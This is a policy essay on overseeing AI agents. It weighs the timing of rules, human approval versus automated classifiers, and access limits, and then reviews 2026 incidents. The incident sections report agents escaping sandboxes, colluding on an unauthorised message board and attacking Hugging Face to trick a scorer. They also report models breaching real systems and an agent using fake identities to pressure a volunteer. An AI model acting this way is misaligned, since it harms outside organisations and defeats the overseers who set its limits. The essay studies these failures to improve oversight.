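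The overlap supports the strongest objection to this premise, that the broad principles survive and only their application changes. The objection is largely correct, since people should still oversee agents, test them and answer for them, whether an agent makes 40 payments a day or 4,000. But principles have no effect until someone applies them, and old applications can fail without anyone noticing. For the purchasing company, "a person oversees payments" remains a sound principle after "a clerk approves each payment" has stopped working. The company must then design another check, perhaps a review of unusual invoices and a random sample of the rest, and find out whether it catches errors.

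Better models will also strengthen some preconditions, partly because they make fewer mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to improve the detection of deceptive behaviour as well as enable it. They regard deception as an engineering problem and argue that an agent would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. That reassurance is weaker if models can detect when they are being tested.

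The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is less confident than Narayanan and Kapoor. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the Panel's first brief, which drew on the Hugging Face breach. The immediate lesson was that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, an ordinary failure. The Panel's deeper concern is whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. It leaves this question open, neither predicting a severe loss of control nor taking the uncertainty as a sign of safety. Panel member Qinghua Lu points to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation and medicine as starting points, but warns that they may not be enough.

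### Will replacements arrive in time?

Suppose a government postpones by 16 months a legal duty on organisations that use agents. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of task models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, it would double four times during the delay, a 16-fold increase. If the best model could complete five-hour tasks on the original date, the best model on the new date could complete 80-hour tasks, or two weeks of full-time work.

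The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over 16 months, METR's 196-day figure for the whole period since 2019 gives a factor of less than six, while its 89-day figure for the period since 2024 gives a factor of about 44.

None of these factors measures the growth of granted autonomy, which has almost certainly been slower. Time horizons measure what models can do half the time in tests, not what organisations let them do at work. Reliable performance also lags behind. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold rise in a year, or a little over fourfold in 16 months at that rate. Autonomy levels don't multiply in this way, because an agent at L4 can rise only one level, to L5, however capable the model becomes.

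Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations change slowly even when technology changes quickly. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work around it. Adoption has been slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Most systems that predict crime or insurance risk, for example, use statistical methods that are decades old.

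The calculation is better understood as an estimate of how much autonomy organisations will be able to grant if they choose to. It still leaves out a kind of growth that matters a great deal to the clerk. The purchasing company's payments rose a hundredfold without any single task becoming longer.

Building a replacement can take a few months or many years, depending on who has to act. A company can add a spending cap quickly, but laws and shared standards take longer. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that countries have had more than a century to develop expectations about transport safety, and that nobody held manufacturers responsible for safety in the early decades of the car. *Radical Optionality*, a policy proposal from the legal research group LawAI, argues that regulators built for slower technological change struggle to keep up. The premise is therefore more convincing for laws and standards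 than for a company's own controls.

One answer is that much of the law is already in place. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk sectors have strict rules that apply with or without AI. US regulators supervise medical devices that use AI, and aviation has held AI to its existing safety standards. An invoice is still a debt when an agent is responsible for paying it. On this view, better enforcement of current law matters more than new laws specific to agents.

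Existing law covers a great deal, but it can still leave important questions about agents open. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say it is often unclear how liability law applies to AI. They compare this to small drones in the United States, whose use grew rapidly once the aviation regulator set clear requirements in 2016. Law may also respond only after harm. Automated trading probably contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and new curbs on trading followed.

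Reporting duties have gaps too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) uses the Hugging Face breach to show that the EU's duty to report serious AI incidents has important limits, and that US state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events. It urges regulators to interpret the EU rules according to their purpose so that such incidents don't go unreported. Changing how officials apply an existing law could be much faster than passing a new one. Before drafting new laws, a government could therefore check its existing ones for duties whose wording assumes that a person performs each action.

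### Does acting early cost less?

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, described a timing problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't predict its effects well enough to know what to change. Once it is in wide use, they can see the effects, but other things have come to depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

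The purchasing company faces a small version of this problem. When the agent drafts 40 payments a day, the manager could redesign the process in an afternoon, but he doesn't know which mistakes the agent will make at scale. By the time it makes 4,000, he has a record of its mistakes, but he may also have moved most of the clerks to other jobs and promised suppliers payment within hours. Restoring a serious human check would then mean hiring people and breaking his promise to suppliers.

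Both halves of the dilemma apply to AI. Smith (2026) writes in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, a summary of the AI100 report's conclusions, that few people predicted five years ago where the technology would be today. Anyone who had written detailed rules for agents in 2021 would have been guessing. The dilemma explains why timing is difficult, but it can't settle whether to act early, because that depends on whether a wrong rule or a late one is harder to correct.

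Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too soon may entrench a measure that doesn't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge assumed that wide use would eventually supply the missing information. The newer dilemma is in some ways worse because, if models keep changing and can recognise tests, good evidence about one generation may arrive after the next is already in use.

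Narayanan and Kapoor argue against early rules because the categories that regulation creates may "prematurely freeze" ways of working that people are still inventing. Their example most relevant to agents is a law that separates fully automated decisions from all others. Such a law would count a company's decisions as human if a clerk approved each payment in seven seconds. It would treat another company as having no oversight even if that company sent every doubtful invoice to an expert, audited a sample of the rest and capped the daily total. The law would therefore encourage the weaker practice. For similar reasons, Anthropic objects to making approval of each action mandatory.

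In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* restated its two authors' view that a measure needs stronger justification when it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. A ban on releasing a model because criminals might misuse it could meet all three conditions, while a duty to report incidents involving agents meets few of them, if any. The paper gives the example of encryption software, which the US government once restricted because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

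Narayanan and Kapoor's case against early restriction has limits. A legal review on Jotwell notes that it doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new capability.

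Their own examples also show the risks of delay. US regulators took an early interest in self-driving cars, setting standards, gathering evidence and keeping the power to revoke licences. Cruise, one of the more aggressive companies, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Regulators were slow to act on social media, and researchers still dispute which harms its recommendation algorithms caused. Two examples are too few to establish a general rule, and harm from a car crash is much easier to trace than harm from an algorithm. But the early measures that worked for cars left the technology's design open and gave regulators the means to learn and respond. Acting early in that way probably has fewer drawbacks than acting late, but the case for detailed early rules is much weaker.

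### Three meanings of "in advance"

People who call for governing agents in advance may want rules written now, institutions built now, or agreement now on what will trigger rules later. These proposals carry different risks.

Writing rules now gives everyone certainty, but it is the approach most exposed to Collingridge's dilemma. If the purchasing company decided today that a clerk must approve every payment, it would commit itself to a practice that fails at 4,000 payments a day. A rule that sets the required result, such as a limit on how much money the agent can lose before someone notices, would probably last longer.

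Building institutions now means acquiring the people, information and powers to respond to whatever happens. Narayanan and Kapoor support much of this as "resilience", including technical expertise in government, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. *Radical Optionality* reaches a similar position from the very different premise that there is a real possibility of AI transforming society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did. This is a good place to start because people with such different expectations agree on it. If autonomy grows slowly, some of the capacity will go unused. The purchasing company can prepare in the same way by keeping good payment records and a few people who still know how to investigate an invoice.

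Setting triggers now means deciding what evidence will bring a stricter rule into force, and leaving the rule dormant until then. In his foreword to the International AI Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlights "if-then" commitments of this kind. With a trigger, nobody has to guess when autonomy will grow, and people can agree on it before they know whom it will inconvenience. But a trigger has to be measurable, and there is no settled measure of autonomy. The purchasing company could choose something simpler, such as the number of payments a clerk has to check each day. If it decides that a proper check takes at least five minutes, a clerk can do no more than 96 in an eight-hour day, and the 97th payment would oblige the company to hire another clerk or change how it supervises the agent.

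## Human approval of an agent's actions

While the purchasing company relies on approval, no payment goes out until the clerk releases it. Under supervision by exception, which experienced users of Claude Code tend to move towards, the agent pays unless someone steps in. If the clerk looks away for an hour, every payment the agent makes in that hour goes through.

A person can also approve a plan. Anthropic's Claude Code has a Plan Mode, in which the agent lists the steps it intends to take and the user edits or approves them all at once. The user can still interrupt later. At the purchasing company, the manager might approve a plan each morning to pay every invoice that matches an order and hold any whose bank details have changed. Approving the plan takes a few minutes however many invoices arrive, but it protects the company only if the agent follows the plan and the plan covers the situations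 the agent encounters.

Approving an agent's actions one at a time requires an approver who has time to examine each action, understands what it will do, stays attentive from the first request to the last, and is free to refuse.

### Time and understanding

The estimates of twelve minutes for a draft and seven seconds for a payment were generous because they assumed that the clerk reviews for all eight hours of the working day. If breaks, meetings and phone calls leave six hours, the clerk has nine minutes for each of 40 payments, but only 5.4 seconds for each of 4,000. Nine minutes is still enough for a proper check, while 5.4 seconds is enough to read a name and an amount. If the clerk spent nine minutes on each payment, 3,960 of the 4,000 would not be made that day.

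Requiring more approvals can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two automated guards for the same programming agent, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers 500. The second appears to provide more oversight but has the worse outcome, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes them more likely to approve without thinking. Turan concludes that referring every action is less safe than referring only some. If the purchasing company could identify the most doubtful 1% of its payments, the clerk would have 40 to check and nine minutes for each.

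Having time to review a request doesn't help if the approver can't tell what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the request didn't reveal enough (a few cases involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often approval prevents damage.

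*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed approval designs and found that the most informative displays, such as a view of exactly which lines will change, accompany file edits and plans. Most approval requests in commercial products, however, show a bare command on a single line.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself, so even a clear description of the action may leave it out. For instance, if payments above £10,000 need a director's signature, a clerk might release a valid payment of £9,000, unaware that colleagues have already released two others like it for the same £27,000 order. For the clerk to catch this, the request would have to show the earlier payments too.

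### The August 2026 test

The most direct evidence on attention comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. To compare this model with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do programming work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

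Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands both stopped and how many neither did.

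| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers added almost nothing, at least when they reviewed in this way.

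The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. People call this decline approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason the testers did badly, since about five in six approved the dangerous command even early on. Shorter sessions would help a little but would not make those testers reliable reviewers. Part of the decline may also reflect who was still being tested, because people who get through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

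Anthropic's records of ordinary use are consistent with the test, but it is easier to read too much into them. Users approve 97% of requests for single actions, up from 93% in an earlier company account. Most of these requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They clearly read the plans, but they may reject one because they would prefer a different approach, so the gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates doesn't measure how much better they are at spotting danger in plans than in single actions.

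Many users have stopped approving actions case by case. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, because they let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A company might therefore require approval for every action while its staff had quietly exempted most of the risky ones.

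### How much weight the test can bear

Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that did well in it. It also reports that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, so it has a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions. The vendor's involvement and the published counts make the result more credible than an unsupported claim, but outsiders would need to repeat the test to confirm it.

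A bigger difficulty is that the testers were working in somebody else's test environment, where they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Some of those interviewed said they pay less attention when the agent works in an isolated environment, and 31% of those surveyed said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Human reviewers would probably do better on their own live systems than they did in the August test, though nobody knows by how much.

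Practitioners give a more flattering account of their own behavior. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had grown less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. Either the August testers behaved unusually, or people overestimate their own vigilance, or both.

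The closest independent comparison is less bleak. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or just under eight seconds each.

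That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test, but the tasks differed. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they saw few requests, written in plain language, whereas requests interrupted Anthropic's testers while they were trying to write software. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were also fairly harmless. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and few would call that a failure of oversight. No one's real money was at stake either. Still, the study suggests that approval fails less when requests are few and easy to understand.

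A second group in the same study had help from an AI model, which let eight of the actions through and referred ten to the person. The ten included all seven unrequested actions, but people approved 46% of those seven. This may be partly because the requests used neutral wording and didn't explain why the model had referred them. The result still matters for any company that plans to have software flag doubtful cases for a person to decide. If the purchasing agent flagged every forged invoice and the clerk released nearly half of them, better detection would have achieved little.

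Setting rules in advance didn't solve the problem either. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and in 114 of 140 cases they chose "ask", which postponed the decision. This group blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, the lowest share of the three groups. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

### Automation bias and the freedom to refuse

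Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the broader tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues report that it appears in aviation, medical diagnosis and other settings, and that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The purchasing company's clerk faces a similar difference in effort, because only payments that are held back have to be investigated.

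Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced an error the visible checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the error in only 28 of 71 cases. After 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. The study concerns finished work rather than permission requests, but a clerk who reviews a payment drafted by an agent is doing something similar.

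Successful reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for the others. Skill in the subject also helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience of using agents made no measurable difference. A company that wants better approvals should therefore look for reviewers who know purchasing, and shouldn't assume that knowing the agent is enough.

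Visible mistakes also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task on which the agent had obviously failed, but in one of 11 when one correct task came in between. There were too few cases to measure the difference precisely, but the result suggests that the clerk would be most alert just after catching a forged invoice.

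Refusal is the precondition with the least experimental evidence, and it depends more on the organisation than on the approver's mind. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that people predictably rely on a system that is almost always right, and that training cannot remove this tendency. Colleagues come to blame the person who withholds consent for delays. If the purchasing company has promised its suppliers payment within hours, the manager will complain to a clerk who holds up 50 invoices to make phone calls. If 49 prove genuine, the clerk may hold up fewer next time. The commentary recommends sampling work at random outside the normal queue and giving staff explicit backing to stop an agent when something looks even slightly wrong.

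### Automated review

Anthropic responded to weak human approval by handing most of it to software, as described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo them later. A model called the classifier reviews everything else, including commands and web requests.

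The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve the action, or the web pages and files that the agent has read, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate filter scans those pages and files. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at greater length about anything it flagged. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the session ends.

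The second stage reduces false alarms. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. If the purchasing company used a check with the same error rates and sent every alarm to the clerk, 4,000 genuine payments a day would produce 340 false alarms with the quick decision alone, leaving the clerk about a minute for each alarm. With both stages, they would produce 16, leaving over 20 minutes for each.

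The full process, however, missed more cases in a set of 52 real incidents in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. It missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick decision. Usually the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to have its history permanently deleted. People also find this hard to judge, and Anthropic says it has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

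Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined an early version on tasks with a clear purpose but a deliberately vague permitted scope. The test covered 253 actions that changed something. Of those the system should have stopped, 81% went through, largely because file edits inside the project skip the classifier. The tasks were designed to be difficult, so ordinary use should produce far fewer misses. But the August comparison couldn't have revealed the problem with file edits, because it covered only commands of a kind the classifier reviews.

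Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The classifier now misses 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks, down from 12%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models even with permission checks switched off, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of the result.

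Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work, and a model graded the harm.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes independently about AI security, accepts that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He doubts that any such check could recognise a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of the job. He would rather run agents without access to the data or tools that could cause harm.

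Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option, which its *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes as a research preview for Team customers. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while large organisations and API customers still had to switch it on. In late October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on any plan in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

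People still make several decisions under this arrangement, most of them before the agent starts. They specify which systems the organisation trusts, and they can list actions the agent may never take. They can also require approval for particular actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, explicit instructions to ask still produce a request before the classifier evaluates the action. A purchasing company with a similar product could let the agent read and match invoices freely but require the clerk's consent whenever a supplier's bank details change.

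### Should approval be mandatory?

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic argued that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The August results support this for work like the testers'. A law could require the purchasing company's clerk to click "approve" 4,000 times a day, but proper checks would take 600 hours. Such approval may even do harm if managers see a person's name beside each payment and decide they don't need a spending cap.

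The case for keeping approval applies to a much smaller set of actions. Shavit and colleagues reserved it for decisions in which even a small chance of error is too great. A later review can catch a mistake that is easy to undo, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover, so it needs to be stopped before it is sent. A check that misses 11% or 17% of dangerous actions is a weak final barrier for such payments. A trained reviewer with nine minutes and the authority to refuse is also very different from a tester clicking through requests between programming tasks.

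Anthropic largely agrees. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its engineers call auto mode "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of such systems. They concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action. The remaining dispute is about who decides which actions are consequential, and whether the law should require approval for them.

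A rule that required approval for every irreversible action would bring back all 4,000 requests, because every payment the purchasing agent makes is hard to recover. The company needs a narrower rule, perhaps covering large sums, new suppliers and changed bank details. It should add up related payments so that an invoice can't be split to avoid the rule. If this selects 40 payments a day, the clerk has time to check them. Yan's second group shows that time and good selection may still not be enough, so each request should also include the reason the payment looks doubtful.

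A legal duty could require effective human oversight without requiring a person to approve each action, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems. The purchasing company could test its approval step much as Anthropic tested the programmers, by adding harmless forged invoices to the clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk stops. If the clerk releases 86 out of 100, the approval step isn't protecting the company, even if every payment on record has an approver's name beside it.

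## Limiting what an agent can reach, and being able to stop it

A daily spending cap that the bank enforces doesn't depend on the clerk's attention. But such limits also depend on certain conditions. In the summer of 2026, three of the best-equipped organisations in the field found that theirs had failed.

### Ways to limit an agent

Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that gives a program only the access its task requires. The purchasing agent has to read invoices and orders and pay suppliers on an approved list. It doesn't need the personnel files, and it shouldn't be able to add a supplier or change anyone's bank details. If an employee controls the list, the agent cannot pay a forged invoice from a company that isn't on it. The rule also applies to time. Many programs hold standing privileges, which remain in force when nobody is using them. If the company pays suppliers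 only during office hours, the agent needs no payment rights at night.

Developers often isolate an agent from systems its mistakes could damage by running it in a sandbox, a closed environment designed so that programs inside it cannot affect anything outside. The purchasing company's invoices come from strangers, and any invoice might contain hidden instructions. One agent could open the invoices in a sandbox with no connection to the bank, and pass only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount to a second agent that pays.

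Spending and rate limits reduce the harm that other limits fail to prevent. Suppose the agent normally makes 4,000 payments a day, averaging £500 each, for a total of £2 million. A cap on total daily spending has to be higher than that, so it could still allow a very large theft. A cap on payments to new suppliers protects the company better. If the agent can pay no more than £20,000 a day in total to suppliers added in the past month, and the company takes three days to notice a fraudulent one, the company can lose at most £60,000 to new suppliers in that time. A rate limit restricts how many actions the agent takes in a given period. Over an eight-hour day, 4,000 payments is just over eight a minute, so a limit of ten a minute would not slow normal business. If someone stopped the agent half an hour after it began to malfunction, it could have made at most 300 wrong payments.

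The company can write any of these limits as an instruction or enforce it. If it tells the agent never to pay more than £5,000 without asking, the limit holds as long as the model follows the instruction. The company can instead have the bank reject any larger payment from the agent's account, whatever the model does. An enforced limit has to be outside the agent's control. If the agent's own login can change the bank's setting, the company is still relying on the agent to follow instructions. Instructions remain useful for things no rule can define exactly, such as holding an invoice that looks odd.

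### What limits depend on

Limits on an agent's access work if the organisation can list beforehand what the agent needs to reach, configures the limits correctly, and uses an agent that doesn't look for ways around them.

An agent that matches and pays invoices needs access only to the invoices, the orders, the list of approved suppliers and the payment service. Now suppose the manager gives it an open-ended task, to cut the cost of office supplies by 10%. The agent may need to search the web, read old contracts, email suppliers or open an account with a new seller. Nobody can list all these needs in advance, because the agent may discover them only as it works. The company could grant broad access at the start, but that abandons least privilege. It could also make the agent request access as it goes, but that sends the decision back to a clerk with little time.

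Sometimes an organisation can provide a safe substitute instead. OpenAI now trains agents to browse in an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Stored pages work for training, but an agent that needs a current quote from a supplier has to contact the supplier.

Configuration errors are hard to see because an incorrect limit looks the same as a correct one until an agent runs into it. Newer agents also run into limits more often. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the edge of a sandbox. A newer model that can work on one objective for a long time often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. The same persistence makes the model useful for long tasks.

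### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret string of characters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended the agents to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access, although the sandboxes did connect to a shared internal service for installing software.

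The agents' isolation from each other and from the internet failed. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. About 95% of them were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against hacking switched off.

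The agents' instructions clearly restricted them to one flaw in the target software and warned that any other method would fail. But many of the tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to evade, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Once the attack gathered pace, though, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part.

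The limits contained weaknesses that OpenAI didn't know about, and the agents were also looking for ways around the limits. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) as of security. The shared service made matters worse because agents in separate sandboxes had access to it.

The outside investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The message counts are probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives, which relies more on excerpts that the model chose and summarised.

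OpenAI has since locked away the research model, tightened its sandboxes and redesigned its networks so that compromising one service is not enough to give an agent internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company removed vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, in effect applying least privilege after the event. The company is also training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task proves impossible.

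### Anthropic's breaches and the UK's 122 runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, Claude entered a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

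According to the prompt, the agents had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The false statement also made the agents more dangerous, because they treated the real companies they found as part of a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attacks even after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish that newer models behave better.

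The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had allowed internet access on purpose so that agents could download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

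AISI didn't meet the precondition of listing the access its agents needed. The agents needed some tools, but AISI gave them access to the whole internet. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

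### How far the lesson carries

All three organisations were testing how well models could hack and had deliberately switched off some safeguards, which may have made a large difference. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did.

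These are companies' judgements about their own products, made with hindsight. OpenAI's estimate may be too favourable, because the company had improved its detection using what it learned from the incident. However, the 100-fold reduction suggests that clear instructions and a well-designed product still matter, even though the instructions in the July tests failed.

The purchasing agent works in much safer conditions, because nobody asks it to break into anything and its provider's filters are on. The evidence that agents seek ways around limits applies to it only weakly. Even so, an invoice that matches no order gives the agent a small task it cannot complete, so it should have a permitted way to give up, such as leaving the invoice for the clerk.

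The evidence about configuration applies much more directly. Anthropic's limit failed because two firms misunderstood each other about a connection, and the failure didn't depend on a clever agent. The purchasing company and its software supplier could make the same mistake about a spending cap. They would find out by trying to send a payment above the cap.

Nobody knows how common such incidents are. After Anthropic's disclosure, Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises organisations using agents, wrote that two cases in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. That makes what happened in July look less like an isolated accident, but the total doesn't distinguish serious intrusions from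 minor ones.

### Noticing in time

Being able to stop an agent is a separate principle from limiting what it can reach, because stopping deals with problems that the limits didn't prevent. It works only if someone notices the problem in time, the agent actually stops, and the organisation can reverse what the agent has already done and manage without it.

The incidents above went unnoticed for very different lengths of time. The table also includes a later one from 20 September, when a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access during training. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* gives the timing.

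| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation noticed | What alerted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, breach of Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July | A security alert about unusual use of credentials |
| Anthropic, test runs | From April | 23 July | A review of old records |
| AISI, test runs | From 25 July | 28 July | A general security alert about outgoing data |
| OpenAI, training run | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Monitoring of the agent's behaviour |

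An internal team at OpenAI had seen signs much earlier, in late May, when it observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. When heavy agent activity brought down the shared software service on 4 July, the leaders who handled the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing, and agents regained internet access on the day the rebuilt service came back. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings. Warnings like these need to reach someone who understands them and has the authority to act.

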